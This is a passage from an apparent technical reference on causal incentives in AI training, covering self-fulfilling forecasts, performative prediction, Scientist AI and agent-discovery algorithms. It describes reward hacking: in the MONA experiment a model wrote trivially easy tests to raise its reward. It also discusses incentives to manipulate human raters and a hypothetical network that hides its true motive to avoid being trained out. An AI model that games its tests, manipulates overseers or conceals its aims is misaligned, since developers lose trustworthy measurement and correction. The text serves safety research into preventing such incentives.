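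A model therefore has an incentive across rounds only if some process selects models for how well they do across rounds. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs. A content recommender, for example, can change what its users like or drive some of them away. They found that adding meta-learning, in which an outer process tunes the learner itself, could reveal a previously hidden incentive to exploit such shifts. In their toy recommender environment, strong meta-learners improved their performance by shifting their inputs. Meta-learning and Q-learning (a standard reinforcement learning method) both sometimes failed the paper's tests for this behaviour, but passed when the researchers applied their mitigation. These systems were small, and the results can't be used to estimate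 how strong the effect would be in a language model, whose output might be a tiny share of its successor's corpus.

The theory also fits repeated training poorly, because it handles one decision at a time. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt and colleagues discuss two workarounds. The first treats all decisions but one as fixed, but the purpose of retraining is to let the second model adapt to the second corpus. The second treats the whole policy as a single decision, as the two-round diagram does, but then the analyst can't tell which output the incentive belongs to.

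Bengio and colleagues keep the physical arrow but remove its route into the objective. Their predictor may forecast the effects of its own published answers, and later datasets may record those effects, but no signal from them reaches the run that produced the answers. They state the requirement formally using relabellings of the future that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. If σ is such a relabelling and σQ is the predictor Q with its queries relabelled by σ, then a training objective J must satisfy J(Q) = J(σQ). The training updates must have the same symmetry.

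Their example is a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of a step up equals the published forecast of a step up when that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Publishing any forecast in that range makes it true, so accuracy alone doesn't stop a predictor from choosing where the number drifts. Symmetry limits the choice, because a predictor that pushes the number up at 3 must push it down just as hard at −3. It therefore cannot steer the number towards 5 from both sides, but it can still steer it towards 0, because that pattern is symmetric. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the protection depends on how many symmetries the world has. They require the training process to be symmetric, but not every predictor along the way, because a half-trained network will almost certainly make asymmetric errors.

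### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In the causal diagram of reinforcement learning from human ratings, the prompt affects the response, the response determines its surface features and its actual quality, both of these affect the rater's opinion, and the opinion determines the reward. The response is the decision and the reward is the utility.

When raters score the model's responses, the path from its output to its reward runs through the outside world. The rater's opinion carries a control incentive, and so do length, confident tone and anything else the rater reacts to. If raters wait to see whether a forecast of a bank run comes true, the depositors and the run are also on the path, and the policy has an incentive to influence both. The bank is off the path if raters judge the forecast immediately. The model's own later text is on the path too, because each sampled token becomes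 context for the next one and the reward depends on the whole response. In pretraining, the context comes from the file, so the model's predictions don't affect the text that follows.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a diagram of how this goes wrong:

response → surface features → estimated reward ← unobserved aspects of preference → true preference.

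Surface features lie between the response and the estimate, so they carry a control incentive. No directed path leads from the response to the true preference, so the graph gives an optimal policy no incentive to improve it. The graph is deliberately pessimistic, since it would need another arrow if the reward model tracked quality at all.

The modeller chooses where to place such features in the diagram. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) contrasts its graph with earlier ones that treat relevant features as effects of the prompt and the response. Its own graph treats the human intention in the prompt, and a hidden "artefact" that captures context-free influences, as causes of the response. By the path criterion, a response has no control incentive on its own causes. This doesn't rule out control incentives for a policy trained on the resulting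 rewards, because the graph is for training the reward model on existing responses, and the policy's own diagram has to start from the response it chooses.

Automatic tests can replace the rater. The causal path then runs from the response through the test results to the reward. If the model can write or edit the tests, a path also runs through the tests themselves. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a two-step version with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model first wrote test cases, earning a reward if they were valid and correct, and then wrote code that was graded partly by those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests. Its measured reward rose, while its score on separate, high-quality tests stayed low.

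Their remedy, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. In ordinary training, the diagram for the test-writing step has a path from the tests through the code's grade to a later reward. MONA's diagram excludes later rewards from that step's utility. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the step then has a control incentive only on the current state and rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also creates incentives on later ones. In the experiment, MONA had a lower measured reward but a higher score on the separate tests. The overseer's approval is still on the path, so the model has a reason to manipulate the overseer within a single step.

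Another approach leaves the influence in place but doesn't reward it. The tutorial by Carey and colleagues describes path-specific objectives for a recommender that might get more reward by changing its users' tastes. The designer computes the reward from the preferences users would have had after seeing safe content. Their actual preferences may still shift, but they are no longer on a causal path from the recommendation to the reward.

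### From the optimal policy to the trained network

All these conclusions are about an optimal policy for a diagram that somebody drew. Carey and colleagues say that incentives predict behaviour imperfectly, and that the prediction assumes the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. A diagram of reinforcement learning can show that flattering the rater increases reward, but not that a given network has learned to flatter.

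Ånestrand (2024), in *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, examines the step from a causal diagram of training to one of deployment. A graph of training has separate nodes for the policy, action and reward at each step, and all three affect the next policy. An influence diagram compresses this into a single decision made after learning has converged. Ånestrand shows how to derive a converged model from the graph of the learning process, but the result describes goal-directed behaviour only under certain conditions. Deployed networks have usually not converged to an optimum, so the influence diagram can describe them incorrectly even if all its arrows are correct.

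A missing path in the diagram can also mislead. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an actor-critic system, in which the actor chooses actions to get good scores from the critic, and the critic learns to predict the real reward. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and the path through the outside world leads only to the real reward, so the single-agent criterion finds no control incentive on the world. But the actor still behaves as if it were trying to control the world, because the critic has learned which actions lead to reward.

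Pretraining has the cleanest of the four diagrams, but Bengio and colleagues don't treat the missing incentive as proof of safety, because an optimiser might form inside the network and pursue something that training never rewarded. They prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss among randomly initialised networks, and C bounds how much training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is probably small because training gets no signal from consequences. The path missing from the diagram therefore supports only the claim about C, and the conclusion also depends on R being tiny.

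When a path does exist, very different motives can fit it equally well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a reward model's score, and whose reward determines how much influence its habits of thought have after deployment. One network might want the reward itself. Another might want a long-term outcome, such as more paperclips, and collect reward only so that training leaves it in place. A third might have many narrow habits, one for each kind of exercise, that happen to produce a high score together. Developers could try to tell some of these apart by credibly offering a high reward for harmful behaviour. A network that wants reward would take the offer, even knowing that the developers would then try to train the behaviour out, while one that wants influence after deployment would refuse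 to avoid revealing its motive.

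## Predictions that change what they predict

A causal diagram can show that a forecast affects its own score through the outside world, but not how far a forecaster would go to exploit this. The bank example is numerical, so it can be solved exactly. All the calculations for it below are original to this reference.

### Solving the bank example

The newspaper publishes a probability q, and the true chance of a run becomes 0.2 + 0.6q. An honest forecast has to equal the chance that it produces:

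q = 0.2 + 0.6q, so 0.4q = 0.2 and q = 0.5.

If the paper publishes 0.5, a run happens half the time, and the log score (in natural logarithms) is ln 0.5 = −0.693 whether or not it happens. The expected score of any forecast is

S(q) = (0.2 + 0.6q) ln q + (0.8 − 0.6q) ln(1 − q).

| Published forecast | True chance of a run | Error | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 | −0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.560 | 0.040 | −0.689 |
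| 0.70 | 0.620 | 0.080 | −0.679 |
| 0.835 | 0.701 | 0.134 | −0.665 |
| 0.90 | 0.740 | 0.160 | −0.677 |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 0.196 | −0.957 |

The honest forecast has a lower expected score than several wrong ones. Publishing about 0.835 gives the best expected score, although a run then happens only 70% of the time. By symmetry, publishing 0.165 scores just as well, and a run then happens 30% of the time. The score therefore gives the forecaster no reason to prefer a bank that usually survives to one that usually fails. Either forecast gains only 0.028 over the honest one, but shifts the chance of a run by 20 percentage points.

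The slope of the expected score shows where the gain comes from:

S′(q) = (0.2 + 0.6q − q) / (q(1 − q)) + 0.6 ln(q / (1 − q)).

The first term pulls the forecast towards the true chance. The second is the reward for influence, and its factor of 0.6 measures how strongly depositors respond. At q = 0.7 the pull is −0.38 and the reward is +0.51, so exaggerating further raises the score. The two terms cancel at 0.835. Both are zero at 0.5, but the score has a local minimum there, so moving either way raises it. If the factor were below 0.5 and the honest forecast were still 0.5, the score would instead be highest at the honest forecast.

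### Stable and optimal predictions

Retraining instead moves the forecast toward 0.5. Suppose the paper starts by publishing 0.9 and runs follow 74% of the time. A new forecaster trained on that record publishes 0.74, which produces runs 64.4% of the time, so the next one publishes 0.644. The next two forecasts are 0.586 and 0.552. Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to 0.5, and after ten rounds the forecast is 0.502.

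Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named these two outcomes in *Performative Prediction*. In their framework, deploying a model with parameters θ produces data with a distribution D(θ). A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest average loss when each candidate is judged on the data it would produce. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data this one produces, so retraining returns the same model. In the bank example, 0.5 is stable, while 0.835 and 0.165 are optimal.

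Their example is a biased coin. With one choice of constants, the coin would land heads 60% of the time if the forecast had no influence. Each percentage point the forecast rises above 50% adds a quarter of a point to the chance of heads. The stable forecast is then 63.3%, and it is accurate. Under squared error, the optimal forecast is 70%, although the coin then lands heads only 65% of the time.

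Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. The response is weak enough if ε < γ/β, where ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss and β is its smoothness constant. If any of these assumptions fails, retraining can fail to converge. In one of their examples, an event happens whenever the forecast is below one half and never happens otherwise, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The loss of a large neural network isn't convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence for language models.

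The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) emphasises that neither property implies the other in general. An optimal forecast need not even be the best one for the situation it creates. When the published forecast is 0.835, the chance of a run is 70%. If that chance stayed at 70%, a forecast of 0.70 would score −0.610. But publishing 0.70 would lower the chance to 62%, and the score would be −0.679.

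Whether to aim for a stable or an optimal model depends on the forecast's purpose. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal, and they develop algorithms that directly minimise the loss after deployment. These algorithms suit a lender who wants fewer bad loans and doesn't mind if the model helps reduce them. For someone who wants a forecaster with no stake in events, the same algorithms would train in the unwanted behaviour.

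### Why proper scoring rules don't secure honesty

A strictly proper scoring rule gives an honest forecast the highest expected score when the forecast has no influence on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that no such rule does this in general when the forecast does have influence. For every strictly proper rule, and every honest forecast that isn't on the edge of the range, they construct a world in which that forecast is the only self-consistent one but another forecast scores higher. The construction works even in worlds that dampen the forecaster's influence.

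Under these rules, an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of the true probabilities, so it is highest at some extreme, where one outcome is certain. With the log score, for example, the forecaster expects −0.693 for an event with a 50% chance and −0.325 for one with a 90% chance. A forecaster who can make events more predictable can therefore score higher, even if the forecasts become somewhat less accurate.

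Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, when the world's response to forecasts is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the optimal forecast is almost never honest. The bank example is unusual because its honest forecast is exactly where influencing the outcome earns no reward. If depositors responded only a third as strongly, so that the chance of a run were 0.2 + 0.2q, the honest forecast would be 0.25, but the best-scoring one would be about 0.19, with a true chance of 0.24.

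Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under the log score, the distance between the optimal forecast and the true probabilities is at most 0.316L, where L is the largest rate at which the true probabilities change with the forecast. They measure distance across both outcomes together, so for the run alone the bound is about 0.22L. With L = 0.6, that is 13.4 percentage points, almost exactly the error in the bank example. The quadratic score, which penalises squared error, does worse in this example. A forecaster scored that way would predict a run with certainty, because its expected squared error would be 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the honest forecast. The log score prevents this because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who is certain and wrong.

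With two outcomes, a scoring rule can keep the error as small as one likes if the penalty for a small misreport grows exponentially across the range of forecasts. To keep the bank forecast within one percentage point of the truth, such a rule would have to penalize a small misreport about 22,000 times more near 2/3 than near 1/2. A network trained on it might hardly learn to forecast near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that guarantees an arbitrarily small error with two outcomes has a similar defect, and that no proper rule can guarantee this with three or more. In their simulations of 948 random worlds with five outcomes, the optimal forecast under the quadratic score was on average 0.10 away from the truth.

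Other schemes change more than the formula. Chan adds audits to a two-outcome model and finds a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate. *Joint Scoring Rules* considers experts who advise someone choosing between actions. These experts can gain by steering the choice towards the action with the most predictable result. Putting them in zero-sum competition removes this incentive, roughly because an expert gains nothing from an easier question if its rival finds the question easier too.

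### Which learning algorithms use the influence

The analysis so far concerns the forecast that scores best, but whether training finds that forecast depends on the learning algorithm, even when the scoring rule stays the same. An ordinary supervised learner observes whether a run happened and adjusts its forecast to give that outcome a higher probability. On average, this adjustment follows only the first term of S′(q), the pull towards the truth. It omits the second term because the calculation treats the outcome as given. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as a stop-gradient, after the programming instruction to treat a quantity as constant.

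A learner that tries different forecasts and reinforces those that score well follows both terms, because each score reflects the forecast's effect on depositors. Many kinds of reinforcement learning work this way. So in the bank example, supervised learning on observed runs moves toward 0.5, while reinforcement learning with the same log score can end up at 0.835.

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues tested this kind of difference in environments small enough that a learner should find any incentive it can detect. They distinguish incentives that are present from incentives that are revealed to the learner. An incentive is present if exploiting it would improve performance. If it is revealed, the learner would learn to exploit it given enough capacity and training.

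In their first "unit test", a learner predicts two numbers at each step. Both targets are random with an average of zero, so the best prediction for the current step is zero for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for one target removes the randomness from the other at the next step. A learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts a larger error now to make its later predictions easier.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next step. The researchers set the agent to count only the immediate reward, so it should defect every time.

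Simple learners almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, even though the loss and reward formulas were the same. The selection step compares learners after their earlier choices have had effects, so it favours those whose choices made their future easier.

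Failures occurred even when selection took place after every step, so a longer time horizon was not the only cause. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is receiving the benefit, so cooperation appears beneficial. To test this, they ran Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, without any outer selection and set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An algorithm designed to optimize only immediate reward can therefore still produce an agent that acts as if it valued future rewards.

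The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner faces the results of its actions. This reduced failures in the unit tests to nearly the level of the simple learners, although with ten learners and selection at every step, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more. The extra shift appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate, apparently because weaker learners could not find the opportunity to change users' interests.

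Oesterheld and colleagues generalised the warning in 2023, pointing out that a search over training settings that selects by accumulated score can bring back the influence that a stop-gradient had removed. Bengio and colleagues rule out the same kind of selection by forbidding anyone to choose checkpoints by how their published forecasts turn out.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Retraining for accuracy can favour some outcomes over others even without such selection. The alignment researcher Abram Demski discussed this worry informally in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story in his 2019 sequence *Partial Agency*. The story is about a machine built to predict whatever people ask about, and the suspicion that its predictions are shaping events.

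The original bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues has three self-consistent forecasts of failure: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If retraining starts from 0.55, the forecasts fall to 0.1 and the bank is fairly safe. If it starts from 0.65, they rise to 0.9 and the bank will probably fail. Nobody chose the outcome, and the learning algorithm only corrected its errors. Because every final forecast is accurate, an auditor who checked the forecasts against the record would find nothing wrong.

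A capable predictor might also skip the intermediate rounds. If its data show that its earlier forecasts of runs tended to come true, forecasting another run may be the most accurate choice, and the forecasts then keep fulfilling themselves without any retraining. This would require the predictor to recognise that the forecast depositors will read is its own. It would have to learn this as it learns any other fact, from training data that are mostly not about itself. This is not hard for a language model trained on text that discusses language models.

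The story makes a good case that accurate prediction can accompany harmful influence, but a much weaker case that the predictor has a preference. The predictor ends up at 0.9 because retraining started at 0.65, and a slightly different start would have led it to 0.1. A forecaster that wanted a run would have tried to reach 0.9 from either starting point.

### Forecasts that count only when nobody reads them

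One remedy is to score a forecast only if it had no chance to influence anything. After the forecaster writes down its answer, a random device decides whether the newspaper publishes or seals it. Most forecasts are published and never scored. When the newspaper seals one, it waits to see whether there is a run and then scores the forecast. Such a system is called a counterfactual oracle, and Oesterheld and colleagues mention it as the usual approach in earlier work on AI oracles, including a 2017 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke.

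The forecaster doesn't know in advance which case it is in, and only the sealed case affects its score. Its best answer is therefore the chance of a run if nobody reads the forecast. The forecast can no longer affect the score by influencing depositors, so the forecaster has no instrumental control incentive on them.

Suppose the chance of a run would be 0.3 without any forecast. The oracle's forecast is 0.3, but if the newspaper prints it, the true chance becomes 0.38. Readers then have an accurate forecast for a world in which they didn't read it. This may be what they want from a warning, since a flood forecast is useful if it describes what will happen to people who stay put. This kind of forecast is less useful to an investor, who has to act in a world where everyone else has seen the number too.

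The method also needs many forecasts. If the device seals one in a hundred, it takes 100,000 forecasts to get 1,000 scores. Sealed forecasts must also stay unpublished, so the newspaper must sometimes withhold a forecast of 0.9 while depositors lose their money. And the oracle's answers are harmless only to the extent that its incentive works, because a network that had picked up some other aim in training could still use the published answers to pursue that aim.

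### Keeping the choice outside the predictor

In Scientist AI, the project behind Bengio and colleagues' paper, the predictor may forecast its own influence, but a separate program decides what to publish.

For each number the newspaper might print, the predictor estimates the chance of a run if that number were printed. In causal terms, setting the printed number is an intervention on the published forecast. With the straight-line bank, the predictor would estimate 0.32 if the forecast were 0.2, 0.5 if it were 0.5 and 0.74 if it were 0.9. The surrounding program, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, would find that only 0.5 is consistent, meaning that the estimate equals the forecast. With the three-way version, the scaffold would have to choose between 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. It could apply an explicit rule that an auditor could read, such as preferring the consistent forecast with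 the fewest predicted harms. If no forecast were consistent, the scaffold could publish the one closest to its resulting estimate.

Forecasts still have influence under this approach, since somebody's rule decides whether the bank is likely to fail. But the rule is in code that people can inspect, so the decision no longer depends on accidents of retraining or on a network's optimization for a better score. The predictor must still correctly predict how depositors will react to numbers the newspaper has never printed, which is much harder than forecasting from past frequencies.

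The design also differs from ordinary text prediction in its training data. A program first rewrites most sources as records that somebody made a claim, so "the bank is sound" becomes "the chairman said on Monday that the bank is sound". The predictor then estimates whether the underlying claim is true. Bengio and colleagues hope this will stop it from adopting the aims of the people whose words it reads, as a model trained to continue those words might. They specify what the rewriting must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it.

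Bengio and colleagues' safety argument covers harms that come from the predictor's own misalignment, not misuse by people or mistakes caused by a lack of data. *AI Safety* (2026) endorses the approach but proposes supplementing the predictor's assessments with partly independent controls. The guarantee doesn't extend to existing language models, because the predictor doesn't start from a pretrained one, although the researchers suggest fine-tuning one in this way as an experiment.

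## Mechanised causal graphs and the discovery of agents

In all the influence diagrams so far, somebody first marked the forecast as a decision and the score as a utility. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues try to replace that judgement with experiments. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. An experimenter can therefore change what a system's actions do, give the system a chance to learn of the change, and check whether its policy changes.

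### Mechanisms as variables

In an ordinary causal graph, each variable has a rule for how it depends on its causes, and causal modellers usually assume that changing one rule leaves the others unchanged. Altitudes differ between countries, for example, but altitude affects air temperature by the same physical law everywhere. Agents break this assumption. If the ice starts to reverse most of the mouse's steps, a mouse that knows this changes its rule for choosing a direction.

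A mechanised causal graph represents this by adding one mechanism variable for every ordinary variable. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its decision rule. The mechanism for its position is p, the probability that it ends up where it meant to go, and the mechanism for its utility is q, the probability that the cheese is on the right. Arrows can run between mechanisms. An arrow from p to the decision rule means that changing p, while holding the other mechanisms fixed, sometimes changes the rule.

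Kenton and colleagues use repeated trials to explain what it means to intervene on a mechanism. The experimenter puts the mouse on the ice repeatedly, and the mouse can adapt only between trials. Changing the ice in every trial is a mechanism intervention. Once the mouse has stopped learning, the experimenter infers its decision rule from many further trials. Pushing the mouse to the left in a single trial is an ordinary intervention, and the mouse cannot adapt to it in time. Mechanism and ordinary interventions correspond, respectively, to the pre-policy and post-policy interventions described earlier.

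### Terminal edges

The mouse's decision rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese. To distinguish what the mouse values for itself from what it values only as a means, the experimenter cuts some of the causal links. A *structural* mechanism intervention makes a variable independent of its causes. For example, the ice could send the mouse left or right at random, whichever way it chose to go.

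Take an arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V. The arrow is a *terminal edge* if it meets two conditions:

1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after structural interventions have stopped W from affecting its children, the variables that W directly causes.
2. V's mechanism stops responding to W's mechanism once structural interventions have stopped V from affecting its own children.

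The first condition picks out variables that matter for their own sake, and the second picks out behaviour that changes because of its effects.

At p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, the mouse goes right. Lowering either p to 0.25 or q to 0.1 makes it go left, so both mechanisms have arrows to the decision rule. Now suppose the mouse gets cheese half the time wherever it ends up. Changing p no longer affects the decision rule, so the arrow from p fails the first condition. The arrow from q passes, because utility has no children to cut off. Now suppose instead that the ice throws the mouse about at random. Changing q no longer affects the decision rule, because neither choice is better than the other. The arrow from q therefore also meets the second condition and is terminal.

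### Two algorithms and their assumptions

Kenton and colleagues' Algorithm 1 takes each pair of variables, holds all the others fixed, changes one of the pair and checks whether the second responds. It repeats this for every setting of the other variables and draws an arrow from the first to the second if the second ever responds. It then checks the arrows between mechanisms against the two conditions.

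Algorithm 2 converts the result into an influence diagram. A variable is a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, and a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. If no mechanism responds to any other, the output is an ordinary causal graph with no agents.

The correctness theorem says that the two algorithms recover the true diagram of any game that satisfies five assumptions:

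- After any set of mechanism interventions, every agent maximises its expected utility.
- Agents break ties between equally good rules in a fixed order, so they never switch for no reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
- The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its causes.
- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent and contains at least one of each.

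The main step of the proof starts from the same construction as the argument for the path criterion. Every variable on a path from the decision to a utility copies the one before it, so the agent chooses 1. If the experimenter inverts the last step, the agent chooses 0, so its rule has changed in response to the utility's mechanism. Once the experimenter cuts the decision off from its effects, every rule yields the same utility and the agent has no reason to switch.

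The last assumption fails when two agents share a utility. In a game where a robot helps a human whose preferences it cannot observe, and both receive the same payoff, Algorithm 2 assigns all the decisions to a single agent. The first assumption is a bigger problem for neural networks, because no trained network responds optimally to every possible change. Under weaker conditions, the algorithms still find the real decisions but may also report false ones. So although the theorem shows that the procedure would recognise an ideal agent, a system that passes may not be one.

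### Applying the test to the bank

The calculations for the bank in this section are original to this reference. The variables are the forecast, the event (a run or no run) and the score. The forecast affects both the event and the score, and the event affects the score. The three mechanisms are the forecast rule, the depositors' response (a run has probability 0.2 + 0.6q) and the scoring formula.

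Consider first a forecaster that the newspaper keeps retraining on observed runs, which settles at 0.5. Suppose depositors become calmer, so that the chance of a run is now 0.1 + 0.6q. The new self-consistent forecast solves

q = 0.1 + 0.6q, so 0.4q = 0.1 and q = 0.25.

At a forecast of 0.5, runs now happen 40% of the time, so the next forecaster publishes 0.40. Later forecasters publish 0.34, then 0.304, and so on towards 0.25. The forecast rule has responded to the depositors' mechanism, whereas a frozen forecaster keeps publishing 0.5.

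The arrow from the depositors' response to the retrained forecast rule is not terminal. The event's only child is the score. If the newspaper replaces the score with a constant, training has no signal, and the forecast no longer changes with the depositors' response.

The score has no children, so its arrow meets the first condition if changing the scoring formula changes the forecast after retraining. Suppose the newspaper swaps the two halves of the formula, so that the forecaster gets ln q when there is no run and ln(1 − q) when there is one. With the calmer depositors, retraining moves the forecast from 0.25 to 0.5625, the solution of q = 0.9 − 0.6q. With the original depositors, the same swap would have left the forecast at 0.5, so Algorithm 1 has to try many combinations of settings. To test the second condition, we make both the event and the score independent of the forecast. Changing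 the constant score from 0 to 1 then creates no incentive to change the forecast, so the arrow is terminal.

| Arrow into the forecast rule | Retrained forecaster | Frozen forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| From the depositors' response | Present, not terminal | Absent |
| From the scoring formula | Present, terminal | Absent |

The forecast is therefore a decision, the score is a utility, and the run is a chance variable. By this definition, the forecaster together with its training process is an agent that pursues a good score, but the frozen forecaster is not an agent.

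The verdict stays the same if nobody reads the forecast. If the forecast is sealed in an envelope and the chance of a run falls from a constant 0.5 to a constant 0.25, the retrained forecast still follows, and the scoring formula still has its terminal edge. A process that learns to forecast rain is therefore an agent too, and so is pretraining on a fixed corpus, but neither result implies a preference about anything outside the score, such as rain or banks. By contrast, a forecaster that wanted a bank run would publish 1 if depositors followed its forecasts and 0 if they did the opposite, even if nobody kept score, and the depositors' mechanism would then have the terminal edge.

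The test produces the same graph whether training exploits the predictor's influence or ignores it. A reinforcement learner that maximises the log score publishes 0.835 or 0.165 with the original depositors. With the calmer depositors, its best forecast is about 0.047, which produces a true chance of about 0.128. Its rule responds to the same two mechanisms as the supervised learner's, and the same arrow is terminal. The path criterion for incentives, applied to this graph, would allow a control incentive on the run in both cases, although the supervised learner does not use its influence. The theorem does not apply here, because its first assumption is that the learner maximises its score, and a learner that settles at 0.5 does not.

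A more selective experiment, which replaces 0.2 + 0.6q with a constant chance of 0.5, does separate them. The honest forecast is 0.5 before and after the change, so the supervised learner's forecast does not change. The reinforcement learner's forecast moves from 0.835 to 0.5, because it no longer has any influence to exploit. This intervention is also closer to the informal definition of an agent than making the depositors calmer, because it changes the effect of the forecast without changing the honest forecast.

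### Thermostats, frozen networks and news in the prompt

The frozen forecaster is in the same position as the thermostat that keeps switching a rewired heater. Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. Tom Everitt, a co-author, extended this to biology in a discussion of their summary on the Alignment Forum. In his view, a spinal reflex expresses a decision by evolution, which would have produced a different reflex in a different kind of world. He contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves, and counted humans among them because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

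Frozen language models are harder to classify than thermostats because they can receive new information through the prompt. If the prompt explains that the chance of a run used to be 0.2 + 0.6q and is now 0.1 + 0.6q, a capable model may well change its forecast from 0.5 to 0.25 without any change to its weights. Kenton and colleagues say that their method reliably classifies humans as agents, and note that an experimenter can easily tell a human in ordinary language that the consequences of an action have changed. It would be odd to let experimenters inform people this way but not language models.

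MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in an essay on agency for the Causal Incentives Working Group, argue that adaptation comes in degrees. They borrow a ladder from Dennett, on which creatures adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning or by learning from others. They think language models probably belong on the top rung, since people can teach them some things in the prompt and they learn a great deal from human writing during pretraining. They report no experiments on this but propose measurements, such as how quickly a system adapts and how well it performs with and without an intervention.

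Whether adaptation in context makes the frozen network an agent depends on how the modeller treats the context. If the context is a variable in the graph, the network's rule is a function from contexts to forecasts. The news changes the network's input and so its forecast, but not the function. If the modeller leaves the context out, the rule is just the distribution of forecasts that the network gives for this bank, and the news changes it. Abel and colleagues make the same point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* about any policy that maps inputs to actions. One observer may count every change in output as adaptation, while another sees a fixed function.

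A theorem helps to locate the agent in the second model. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) study when a coarse causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. Any variable counts as an agent if it is given a constant utility, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. They prove that a coarse variable cannot be a non-trivial agent if all the detailed mechanisms inside it are fixed and the coarse model preserves every distinction among its inputs. A frozen network has a fixed mechanism, but a network merged with the person who updates its prompt does not, because what that person writes depends on the bank. The system that adapts is therefore the network together with its source of news. If a system searches the web for itself, that source may be part of the same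 program.

Adapting is still not enough, because a terminal edge must meet a second condition. Suppose the prompt also says that nobody will read or score the forecast. A predictor continuing an honest newspaper article would probably still write 0.5 when the prompt gives the chance of a run as 0.5, and 0.25 when it gives 0.25. The edge isn't terminal, because the forecast tracks the event even when the forecast has no effects, as a thermometer's reading tracks the temperature.

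The result could be different if the article's author is a crank who wants the bank to fail. A predictor that imitates him well should switch from 1 to 0 when the prompt says that depositors now do the opposite of what they read, whether or not anyone scores its predictions. It should stop responding to news about how depositors react when the prompt says that nobody reads him. This pattern would be a terminal edge from the event, and so evidence of a preference about the bank, but only under that prompt. Goal agnosticism concerns preferences that hold whatever the prompt is. To test it, an experimenter would have to make sure that the model treats descriptions of these changes as true, then present them in many contexts that contain no such character.

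### A recommender with a missing arrow

Kenton and colleagues also use mechanised graphs to correct incentive diagrams. One of their examples is a system that recommends content to a user. Rewarding the system for real clicks would give it a reason to push users towards extreme views, which are easier to predict, so *Agent Incentives* had proposed rewarding it for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions. In the influence diagram, the recommendation affects the user's later opinions, but no arrow leads from those opinions to the predicted clicks. The system therefore has no incentive to control the later opinions under the path criterion, and the earlier paper concluded that the design was safe.

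The diagram leaves out where the click predictions came from. If the developers fitted them to records of past users, as is common, the records already contain the effects of earlier recommendations. Suppose that people who watch angry videos become angrier and then click more. The fitted model gives angry videos a high predicted number of clicks, and the system recommends them. If people stopped reacting this way, new records would give lower predictions and the recommendations would change. In the mechanised graph, this is a path between mechanisms:

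how opinions change → how the system predicts clicks → how the system recommends.

Kenton and colleagues say this can be interpreted as goal-directed influence on the user. *Agent Incentives* probably assumes a different procedure, in which the predictions don't depend on how recommendations change people, but both procedures have the same influence diagram. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path criterion is reliable only when no mechanisms other than those of decisions have incoming arrows.

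Their interpretation needs care, because a system can adapt to how people react to its output without trying to cause those reactions. The supervised forecaster at the bank adapts in this way, yet it settles on the honest forecast instead of the one that would exploit people's reaction. The case that the recommender is trying to influence people is stronger, because it selects whatever content has the highest predicted clicks. If changing people's opinions produced many of the recorded clicks, it will tend to choose content that changes opinions. A language model trained only to match text that earlier models influenced is more like the forecaster, even though its training adapts to readers' reactions.

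### The actor and the critic

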